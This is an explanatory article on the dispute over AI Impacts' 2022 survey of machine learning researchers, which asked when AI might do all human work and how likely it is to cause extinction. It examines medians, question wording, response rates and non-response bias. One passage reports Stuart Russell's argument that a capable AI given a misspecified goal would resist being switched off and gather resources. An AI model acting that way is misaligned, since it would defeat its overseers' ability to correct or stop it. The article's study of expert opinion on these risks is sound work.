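# The debate over AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers

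## The survey, the August 2022 post and the first reactions

For the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do all human work, how good or bad the result would be for humanity, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 researchers answered at least part of the questionnaire. Katja Grace, who led the project, published first results on 4 August. They included a median answer of 5% for the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. From early 2023, journalists and campaigners quoted the survey widely, often as proof of what half of AI researchers believe, and critics began to dispute what the group had asked, who had answered and what could be concluded from the answers.

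In a closing note to AI Impacts' questionnaire (2022), the organisers describe themselves as researchers who want to measure AI progress and understand its consequences. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the survey, and Weinstein-Raun analysed the data with Zach Stein-Perlman and John Salvatier. Grace was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the survey, which it reports together with a larger one from 2023. The funders it lists are Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports the effective altruism movement, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

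In 2016, Grace and other colleagues had surveyed authors from the same two conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the web page that sets out the method and results, calls the new survey a rerun with almost identical questions. AI Impacts repeated the questions to see whether opinion had changed. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many questions, so most of its answers are hard to compare with those from 2016 and 2022.

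### Whom the group asked, and what each person saw

The researchers had all published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. AI Impacts took the full list of authors, split it at random with another team that was preparing its own survey, and looked for email addresses in papers, public data and the records of earlier surveys. It found about 4,271 people to contact, and 738 of them replied, a response rate of 17%. Some of those 738 stopped partway, and Grace and colleagues report that 536 finished the survey.

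The survey software gave each participant a random selection of questions, because the full questionnaire runs to 42 printed pages and the group wanted to take up only about 15 minutes of each person's time. The number of answers therefore varies widely between questions. The general question about good and bad outcomes has 559 answers, the one about safety research has 263, and the two specifically about extinction have only 149 and 162. These small counts are mostly a result of the design and don't mean that hundreds of people saw a question and skipped it, but they do make the results less precise.

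Before the analysis, the team dropped answers that were logically impossible, such as a probability that fell as the deadline got later. They also dropped some sets of answers that added up to 100% though the question didn't require it, which suggested that the respondent had misread the question.

### The three risk questions

Most of the survey relies on the concept of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. This is a very high bar, since a machine that outdid people at nearly all office work but could not repair a roof would not meet it.

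The five-outcome question told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". It then asked how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They answered by dividing 100% among five outcomes. AI Impacts gives these results:

| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 24% | 27% |
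| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The mean is the ordinary average: add up all the answers and divide by the number of people. The median is the answer of the person in the middle once all the answers stand in order. Suppose nine people put the chance of disaster at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. The median is 5%, the fifth answer in the row. The mean is 13%, because a few high answers pull it up. The real answers had much the same shape. A quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome 0%, and 48% gave it at least 10%, so the person in the middle sat just below the 10% mark. (The column of medians adds up to only 60%, since a different person may be in the middle for each outcome.)

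Grace added two questions in 2022 because the level of badness in the old one "seemed ambiguous in retrospect" (Grace, 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*). The general extinction question asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. The loss-of-control question had the same wording except for a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median was 10%. Grace called it weird that the narrower danger got the higher number, and suggested that this might only be because different people had answered the two questions.

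### The forecast date and the call for safety research

Grace's post began with the combined forecast, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years, by 2059, provided that science continued without a major disruption. The team had asked each respondent for three points, each pairing a year with a probability, and fitted a gamma distribution, a type of curve statisticians often use for waiting times, to those points. They then averaged all the curves with equal weight and found the year at which the average reached 50%.

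The 2059 date is less precise than it looks. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability after a given number of years. The first group's combined forecast was 29 years and the second group's was 46, which puts the date at 2051 or 2068 depending on the wording. The figure also left out answers about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues later calculated the 2022 forecast for full automation as 2164, although one would expect it to arrive at about the same time as HLMI.

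The group asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. The questionnaire defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable, with examples ranging from making algorithms easier to interpret to policy research. In 2022, 69% of respondents answered "more" or "much more" (68% in the journal article), up from 49% in 2016. The whole rise came from "much more", which went from 14% to 33%. "More" stayed at 35%, and "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%.

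Grace also reported that the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that an argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly right. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research, technical progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years.

### The first threads

Grace's post went up on two forums at once, and the reception was calm. Most of the discussion took place on LessWrong, whose members had been arguing about the dangers of advanced AI for years. The post drew 33 comments there, and commenters paid more attention to the forecast date than to the risk of extinction.

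The combined forecast moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, after six years of rapid progress in machine learning. The pseudonymous writer gwern thought this was a bigger change than it looked. Under a supposed rule called the Maes–Garreau law, people always predict that general AI will arrive safely after their own retirement. By that rule, the forecast should have moved six years later, to 2067, so 2059 was eight years earlier than expected. If the wait kept shrinking by eight years every six years, gwern added, it would reach zero around 2050.

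Another commenter, aog, tested the law on the published data. The survey had not recorded ages, so aog used the time researchers had worked in their main research area as a rough proxy. If researchers put HLMI at their own retirement, the longest-serving ones should expect it soonest. The plot showed almost no correlation, with more experienced researchers expecting a slightly longer wait. Gwern replied that the law had never been convincing and that the point of raising it was to annoy people who believe it.

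aog took the small shift to mean that most researchers had not changed their minds much in response to the past five years of progress. That seems more accurate than gwern's figure of eight years. A forecaster who said 2061 in 2016, and then saw events go as expected, would still say 2061 in 2022, and the wait would be six years shorter only because six years had passed. Only the other two years reflect a change of mind, and even that change is doubtful, because the two ways of asking the question produced answers 17 years apart. Grace and colleagues' final published figures moved the 2022 forecast to 2060, one year earlier than the 2016 forecast.

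This led commenters to ask what such a survey is useful for. Aog doubted that machine learning researchers know much about forecasting and preferred to rely on direct arguments about the technology, but still considered the numbers "relevant information". A member of the survey team, speaking in a personal capacity, said that surveys like this are not much use to people who already follow the subject closely for revising their views on when AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, but are very useful for learning what researchers think, which matters for other reasons. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post appeared as Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a commenter called Munn wrote, by contrast, that if AI researchers believe safety research is important, then it probably is. Much of the later dispute is about whether that inference is justified, but nobody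 in either thread pursued the question in August 2022.

One reader on LessWrong asked what the safety result was among people who had taken part in both surveys. Most of the people surveyed in 2022 had not been surveyed in 2016, so the rise from 49% to 69% could reflect a change in who was publishing as well as a change of opinion. The team had written again to everyone from the 2016 survey, including those who had no paper at the 2021 conferences and so did not count towards the main results. Of this recontacted group, 59% wanted more or much more priority for safety research. That is halfway between the 2016 and 2022 results, which would fit with newcomers accounting for about half of the rise. But the team had not yet looked up what the same people had said in 2016, and those who answered a second time may have differed from the rest all along.

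Some commenters briefly questioned the risk numbers. One suspected that anyone who answered 0% was not really estimating a probability, and others replied that people round their answers. The Effective Altruism Forum thread had only seven comments, one of which asked whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI, had affected who took part. Nobody in either place mentioned the 17% response rate or discussed how the survey's numbers would sound once newspapers quoted them. Grace's post gave neither the response rate nor the number of respondents, though both were on the linked results page. Grace later conceded, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, that the post had been "terse".

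### How the dispute unfolded

The arguments that followed came in bursts, most of them set off by a new publication or by a new round of press coverage.

- 8 March 2023: Grace (2023) published a graph of every respondent's answer to the five-outcome question and spelled out what "median 5%" means. The share of people who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance had risen from 3% in 2016 to 9%. Under the Effective Altruism Forum copy, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, a reader asked what to make of the 17% response rate.
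- April and May 2023: Readers started to check the claim, by then a common one, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. On 9 May the news site Warp News rejected the claim in a fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023).
- January 2024: AI Impacts released the results of its 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and again a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. On 4 January the news site Semafor ran the headline *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*. Later that month Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* carried objections from researchers who had declined to take part or regretted having done so, along with Grace's replies.
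- October 2025: The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the peer-reviewed report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On the last day of the month Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, answered the main criticisms of the method one by one.

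## What the extinction questions measured

### The spread of answers

The answers behind the 5% median varied widely. On the five-outcome question, 25% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 0% chance. Another 27% put the chance above zero but below 10%, 39% put it at 10% or more but below 50%, and 9% put it at 50% or higher.

A respondent who answered 5% thought disaster would probably not happen, but saw one chance in twenty that it would. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace warned against misreading "median 5%" as meaning that 5% of researchers expect disaster, and added that this would be much less alarming than the real result. In the survey, 9% of respondents thought disaster at least as likely as not.

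The share of respondents who answered 50% or higher rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. A change like that doesn't affect the median, because the middle answer stays the same when someone moves from 20% to 60%. It does raise the mean, which went from 9% to 14%. If everyone in this group answered exactly 50%, the group contributed 1.5 points to the mean in 2016 and 4.5 points in 2022, which accounts for three of the five points of the rise.

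Some respondents who saw a real chance of disaster were still optimistic overall. In 2022, respondents on average gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 50% and the two bad ones 31%. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

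### Why the narrower danger got the higher number

The loss-of-control question covers only one route to extinction or disempowerment, which cannot be more probable than all routes together, yet its median answer was twice that of the question covering all routes. No respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. But AI Impacts assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the two groups' views should differ only by chance.

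Much of the gap comes from how a median behaves when people favour round numbers. A commenter under Grace's post noted that many answers ended in 0 or sometimes 5. Few people write 7%, so the median tends to sit on 5% or 10% and jump between them. If eleven people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50%, the median is the sixth answer, 5%. If one of the two people at 5% had written 10%, the median would double to 10%, while the mean would rise only from 12.1% to 12.5%.

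The five-outcome question came close to such a jump in 2022. With 48% of its 559 respondents at 10% or higher, about a dozen more people writing 10% instead of 5% would have carried the median to 10%. The survey's best-known number would then have been twice as large. In 2023, when AI Impacts repeated the questions with more people and added a version with a time limit, the jump is visible in the results:

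| Question, 2023 survey | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome question ("extremely bad") | 5% | 38% |
| General extinction question | 5% | 47% |
| The same, "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 41% |
| Loss-of-control question | 10% | 51% |

In the right-hand column, the figures for the general question and the loss-of-control question are only four percentage points apart. They happen to fall on either side of 50%, so the median answer is 5% for the general question and 10% for the loss-of-control question.

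Chance could explain a gap of this size. With about 150 people answering each question in 2022, chance would often move the share of high answers by four points or more. It is less satisfying as the whole explanation because the oddity recurred in 2023, in the same direction, with 1,321 people answering the general question and 661 answering the narrower one. In samples that large, chance alone would produce a gap of four points about one time in ten.

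AI Impacts also suggested the representativeness heuristic as an explanation. People using this heuristic judge how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Added detail can therefore make a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable. The phrase "future AI advances" brings no particular story to mind, but a machine that people can no longer control is a familiar one.

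One LessWrong commenter blamed the wording for a different reason. The commenter suspected that few people working in AI had ever considered, even for the 10 or 20 seconds it takes to choose a probability, that very smart AI might be hard to control. On this view, respondents had to think of dangers themselves when answering the general question, while the loss-of-control question named one they had missed. If that is right, the gap between answers to the two questions should be widest among people who had thought least about the subject. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. That figure pools the different versions of the question, so it doesn't show whether the gap was wider in this group.

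All of these numbers are consistent with chance plus a slight effect from the wording. They give no reason to think that researchers fear losing control of AI twice as much as they fear AI in general.

### Extinction, disempowerment and "extremely bad"

Both extinction questions group human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Disempowerment could include a future where billions of people are still alive, perhaps comfortably, but machines make every important decision and nobody can change that. The five-outcome question is even broader, because extinction appears there only as an example of an extremely bad result. A respondent who thought literal extinction was impossible could have answered 10% to any of these questions without contradicting themselves.

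Grace became more cautious about this over time. In August 2022 she took the new questions as a sign that people who had chosen "extremely bad" were not just exaggerating lesser disasters, since the medians were about the same. In March 2023 she guessed that many "extremely bad" answers referred to disasters on the level of extinction. By October 2025 she had listed the ambiguity among the survey's most serious limitations in AI Impacts' FAQ. She wrote that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that "there is some evidence that the fraction is low". Some respondents had mentioned other risks in written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things. Grace argued that the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes, because either outcome would effectively be the end of humanity. But she granted that shortening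 the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

The concession seems right, and the earlier inference from similar medians was weak. When answers cluster on 5% and 10%, two questions can share a median of 5% and still get quite different answers. In 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" on the five-outcome question was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the wording, gives the 2023 mean for the general extinction question as 16.2%. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are presumably both extremely bad, so the broader "extremely bad" category should have had the higher mean. The likely cause is that respondents to the five-outcome question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so any probability they gave to disaster had to come from another outcome. The extinction questions did not require this division.

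Other researchers have asked about literal extinction. Karger and colleagues (2023), whose results Grace and colleagues summarise, asked several groups in 2022 how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The experts' 3% is not far below the AI Impacts figure of 5%, so literal extinction could make up a good part of that figure. But the margin of error on the 3% runs from about 0.5% to 10%, the deadline makes the question narrower than the AI Impacts one, and the experts came from a different pool.

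### Assuming the machine and leaving out the mechanism

Two researchers told Scientific American that the questions presupposed the danger. They were discussing the 2023 survey, which used the same wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He pointed out that respondents had to assume for some questions that HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

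The five-outcome question does tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of ever existing, and a 50% chance of being disastrous if it does, should answer 50%, even though that person's overall probability of disaster from HLMI is only 5%. But the two extinction questions contain no such instruction. They ask about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so anyone who doubts that HLMI will arrive can give a lower answer. If the assumption had been inflating the results, the extinction questions should have produced lower numbers than the five-outcome question, but in 2023 they produced higher ones. The difference in format makes the comparison less reliable, but the assumption is unlikely to explain why the median is as high as 5%.

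Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, filled in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction" that didn't specify how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

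In her reply, she defends asking the question but does not address the missing mechanism. A question about total risk can reasonably leave the mechanism open, since naming one would exclude the others. But two people who both answer 10% may have been thinking of entirely different things, one of an engineered virus and the other of a machine that resists being switched off. AI Impacts did make the timing more specific in 2023 by adding the version limited to the next 100 years, and the median stayed at 5%.

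In a separate question, AI Impacts also asked some respondents about a specific mechanism. It quoted an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is roughly that people give a capable machine a goal that leaves out some of the things they care about, and the machine pushes those things to extreme values if that helps it reach the goal even slightly. The machine also tries to stay in existence and gather resources, because it can't complete its task otherwise. In 2022, 58% of those asked called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and only 4% said it was not a real problem. Yet 40% thought it less valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, while 27% thought it more valuable. AI Impacts did not ask them how likely this problem was to end in catastrophe.

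A related worry is that asking about extinction makes people think of it. Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, asked researchers an open-ended question about their main concern. The programme's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named an existential threat from out-of-control AI, and presents the result as a correction to media hype. The correction is weaker than it seems, because the answers were so scattered that even the leading concerns, malicious use and misuse, reached only 11% and 10%. A person can also give extinction a 10% chance while worrying most about something that is already happening.

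The 2023 AI Impacts survey found a similar order of concerns. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. AI researchers can give extinction a probability well above zero when asked, even though most of them evidently don't think of it first.

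### Whether the numbers are beliefs

Some of the answers may also not reflect settled beliefs. The LessWrong commenter who doubted that 0% was a real estimate wanted to see the results without those answers. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999, but no odds, however long, correspond to 0%, so anyone who means it literally is claiming a certainty that no evidence could change. A member of the survey team, again in a personal capacity, defended the zeros as rounding, saying that someone dividing 100% among five outcomes would naturally use whole numbers and might well give one or two outcomes 0%.

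Excluding the zeros would raise the headline median from 5% to 10% or more, because 48 of every 75 remaining respondents gave at least 10%. Treating the zeros as tiny nonzero probabilities would leave the median at 5%, because those answers would still be the lowest. AI Impacts kept the zeros and so reported the lower median.

The answers of 5% and 10% are harder to interpret. Many scientists distrust abstract arguments about technology that does not yet exist, and some may never have treated extinction by AI as a live possibility. Their answers may reflect little more than a feeling that "unlikely" ought to be about 5%, and another wording might have produced a different number. Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis. One might also expect more visible alarm from a profession if half its members truly saw a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.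 In 2022, 59% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

In another survey that Grace and colleagues cite, Michael and colleagues (2022) measured concern without asking for percentages. They asked researchers in computational linguistics whether they agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. That suggests a sizeable minority with real concern, though it can't show whether 5% is the right figure for the median researcher.

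The result hardest to reconcile with the 5% figure comes from Karger and colleagues. They showed one group of respondents the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to state the chance of extinction as "1-in-X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the usual way. Lowering 5% by a full six orders of magnitude would make it 1 in 20 million.

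Grace answered this in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025. She argued that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who thinks the survey calls for a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many people also answered 10% or 50%, and it is unclear what those answers mean if 5% means almost zero. She knew of only one study that had found the effect, and said that even if others replicate it, the lower numbers would not necessarily be more reliable. She also noted that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest, whereas one would expect lower numbers from them if careful comparison with other rare events brought estimates down.

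Her first argument works against the idea that people round a tiny number up to 5%, but less well against the possibility that they had no number to begin with. Someone who believes only that disaster is "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" might choose 5% on a scale from 0 to 100, and one in a million after reading about lightning, and feel that both express the same thought. The answers of people who had thought a lot about the subject don't settle this, because those who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it. Testing both formats on machine learning researchers would help a good deal. Until someone does, the answers are better evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the danger than that they put it at 5%.

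### The results from 2016 to 2024

The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports a median of 20% for "extremely good" outcomes, which fell to 10% in the 2022 survey.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, lower than in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The team's rewording of the question and the definition of HLMI seems a more likely cause than a dip and recovery in opinion within three years. Their other medians, such as 20% for "extremely good" and 10% for "on balance bad", were close to those of 2016.

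The median held steady in 2023, but the share of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least 10% on the five-outcome question fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The change is too large to attribute to sampling error. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones. The average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell, so respondents seem to have moved a little towards the middle, even though their forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 48% from 2022 therefore looks like a high point for that question, although between 41% and 51% of respondents still gave a probability of 10% or more on the extinction questions in 2023.

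In October 2025 Grace still described the results of the 2024 survey as coming soon. AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle summarizes the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Other groups can give much higher answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard University where organisers asked the audience a lightly edited version of the general extinction question. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The study lists several possible reasons, including the edit to the wording, the use of ranges in place of exact numbers, two more years of progress in AI, and the fact that the audience had chosen to come.

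## Whether the respondents speak for the field

Even if every answer were a settled belief, the medians would describe only the respondents. Critics who doubted that the respondents represent AI researchers often treated three complaints as one: that few people answered the extinction questions, that most of those contacted never replied, and that those who replied were more worried than the rest. A small number of answers makes a result less precise, and a low response rate makes a large error possible. Only the third problem, non-response bias, would make the result wrong in a particular direction.

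### The claim of a 4% response rate

| 2022 survey | People | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | about 4,271 | 100% |
| Answered at least one question | 738 | 17% |
| Answered the five-outcome question | 559 | 13% |
| Finished the survey | 536 | 13% |
| Answered the loss-of-control question | 162 | 4% |
| Answered the general extinction question | 149 | 3% |

The survey software randomly chose who would see each question, so a missing answer doesn't necessarily mean that a participant declined to give one. Some critics divided the 162 answers to one version of the extinction question by the 4,271 researchers contacted, and concluded that the survey had a response rate of 4%. If AI Impacts had split the same respondents among ten versions of the question instead of two, the same calculation would have given a response rate below 1% for each version. One forum commenter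 made a similar mistake, taking AI Impacts' note that some of the 738 responses were partial to mean that 80% of participants gave no answer about extinction.

The response rate for a single question should be based only on the people who would have received it if they had taken part. If the software gave the loss-of-control question to a quarter of participants, that group would be about 1,070 of the 4,271 people contacted, and 162 answers would be a response rate of 15%.

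The real fraction for 2022 is unclear. AI Impacts writes on its results page that it put one of the two questions to "a subset" of participants, but doesn't give the subset's size. The flow charts in the journal article show how many answers were analysed, not how many people saw each question. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it, but it isn't clear whether this covers 2022 as well as 2023. If it does, at most about 180 people saw the loss-of-control question and 165 the general one.

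Grace counters in AI Impacts' FAQ that roughly everyone who took the survey answered some version of the extinction question. That is true of the 2023 survey, but in 2022 only 311 of the 738 respondents (42%) did.

The small counts make the estimates less precise. If exactly half of a large population holds some view, a random sample of 149 people will put the share within 8 points of 50% about 19 times in 20. With 559 people the margin is about 4 points, so the five-outcome question is the better guide to opinion in 2022. But sampling error is as likely to make researchers look too calm as too worried, and it has nothing to do with who refused to take part.

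### People who stopped partway

Only 559 of the 738 respondents (76%) answered the five-outcome question. Random assignment does not explain the gap, because every participant received that question, at least in the 2023 survey. Most of those who did not answer had evidently given up.

Grace argues in the FAQ that the 2023 survey left "barely any room for bias from people dropping out", because 95% of respondents reached the end. She considers a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% left early and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question, and finds that the median would still be 5%. However, only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey.

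The same test lowers the 2022 survey's figures more. If all 179 people who answered other questions but not the five-outcome question had given "extremely bad" outcomes a 0% chance, the share of respondents giving at least 10% would fall from 48% to 36%. The median would fall to the answer now about a third of the way up from the lowest, which is above zero but may be below 5%.

There is no evidence that the people who left the survey early were so unconcerned. Some may have quit when they saw the words "human extinction", and others may have grown tired of estimating when machines would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry. But the possibility that they were unconcerned deserves more attention than it has had, because it might help to explain why the average answers moved towards the middle in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 mostly doubted extreme outcomes of any sort, and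 nearly all such people finished the survey in 2023, the averages would have moved this way without anyone changing their mind.

### How far the silent majority could move the result

About 268 of the 559 people who answered the five-outcome question gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts contacted another 3,712 people who did not answer it. The share of everyone contacted who would have given at least 10% could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if none of those 3,712 would have, to 93%, if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how they would have answered.

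The error that non-response causes depends on two things:

error = share of people who are silent × (share among respondents − share among the silent)

In 2022, 87% of the researchers contacted did not answer this question. Of those who did, 48% gave at least 10%. If nonrespondents were half as likely to do so, their share would be 24%, and the survey would overstate the true share by 0.87 × (48 − 24), or about 21 percentage points. The true share would then be about 27%. A low response rate therefore increases the error from any difference between the two groups, but if they do not differ, the error is zero however few people reply.

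For the 27% to be right, 23% of the concerned researchers must have answered the question but only 9% of the others, so concern would have made people about two and a half times as likely to take part. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the same approach in a January 2024 comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). He noted that roughly 40% of respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least 10%, and that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true figure would be about 20%. He found a threefold effect implausibly large, and would have been surprised even by a twofold one, since the invitation had described the survey as being about progress in AI. He expected an effect closer to the largest differences between demographic groups, about 1.5 times, with concern making people either more or less likely to answer.

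Applied to the 2022 answers, these ratios give the following results:

| How likely concerned researchers were to answer, compared with the rest | Implied share of all those contacted who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 23% |
| Twice as likely | 32% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 38% |
| Equally likely | 48% |
| Two-thirds as likely | 58% |

Even the threefold effect would leave nearly a quarter of researchers giving extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10% or higher, so such views would be rare only if the people who hold them were far more likely than others to respond. The median of 5% is more sensitive to response bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance at 5% or higher. If they were more than about 1.4 times as likely as others to take part, the true median was below 5%. Christiano's estimate of a plausible bias is above that threshold, though the true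 median could still be close to 5%.

### Whether 17% is unusually low

Christiano was replying to a commenter called lilly, who thought the response rate was too low to learn much from the survey about AI researchers in general. Lilly pointed out that many medical journals refuse surveys with response rates below 60%. *JAMA* asks for more than 60%, and the *BMJ* for more than 65%.

Such a threshold limits how far non-response can skew the result. With a 60% response rate and the same 48% among respondents, the true share would lie between 29% and 69%, compared with 6% to 93%. A survey below the threshold isn't necessarily biased, but it needs other evidence that its respondents are typical.

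Grace has defended the response rate by comparing it with other surveys' rates. She cites Hamilton (2003), who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of around 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000. This supports the 2023 survey, which had a list of about 20,000 and a rate of 15%, more than the 2022 survey, whose list was about a fifth as long. Lilly also observed that 26% is well above 15%, and that few of the other surveys can have paid respondents so well.

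The 2022 survey's 17% response rate is not unusual for surveys of AI researchers. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues got answers from 524 of the 2,652 people contacted, or 20%, and the one by Michael and colleagues reached about 5% of the computational linguists it was meant to cover. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), which Grace compares with her own, had a 4% response rate. These comparisons don't show that the people who answered AI Impacts were typical, since the respondents to all of these surveys could be unrepresentative in the same way.

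Lilly suggested inviting a smaller random sample and paying each person more, perhaps $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found that hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Grace also asked where lilly had got the idea that many AI researchers are unconcerned, and why that source was less biased than a survey. Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors. Those conversations are much weaker evidence than 2,778 questionnaires, even if the questionnaires came from a skewed group.

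### What recipients could tell from the invitation

Concern about AI can affect who takes part only if people have some idea of what the survey is about. The opening page of AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire describes "a study of progress in artificial intelligence" and mentions neither risk nor extinction. The invitation linked to the 2016 survey's Google Scholar page, which doesn't mention extinction either.

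The survey materials carried logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Markus Anderljung, who had worked on the 2019 survey, asked about the MIRI logo. Stein-Perlman replied that the team had no data on its effect and that he couldn't think of a good way to get any. Anderljung suggested collecting demographic details of non-respondents, as Zhang and colleagues had done. Stein-Perlman agreed that this could reveal some kinds of bias, but not how much of it came from the logo, and Anderljung accepted the point.

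Grace disclosed in the 2025 FAQ that in 2022 she had sent invitations under various combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts and no affiliation. The combinations of logos all had response rates of 8 to 9% before reminders roughly doubled them. She called this "not a careful scientific experiment". She was trying to get more replies, so she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and favoured the versions that seemed to work.

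Even a careful experiment of this sort would have answered only part of Anderljung's question. A MIRI logo could attract as many worried researchers as it put off sceptics, which would make the results more alarming without changing the response rate. Detecting that would require assigning the logos at random and comparing the answers people gave under each. The similar response rates do make it unlikely that the logo attracted many extra supporters.

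People may also have recognised Grace or the survey itself. This was probably less of a problem in 2022 than in later years, because the 2022 results had not yet made the survey famous. Grace adds that the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, when MIRI was less well known and hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

Most participants in 2022 could expect $50, which was meant to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. In March 2023, Grace doubted that the money had raised the response rate much, and therefore that it had done much to reduce bias. In a pilot for the next survey, however, AI Impacts offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, and the group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate.

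### Comparing those who answered with those who didn't

The case for the 2022 survey relies on other years for direct comparisons between respondents and non-respondents. Grace has said that the team compared the two groups' demographics after the 2016 survey and found no great differences. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

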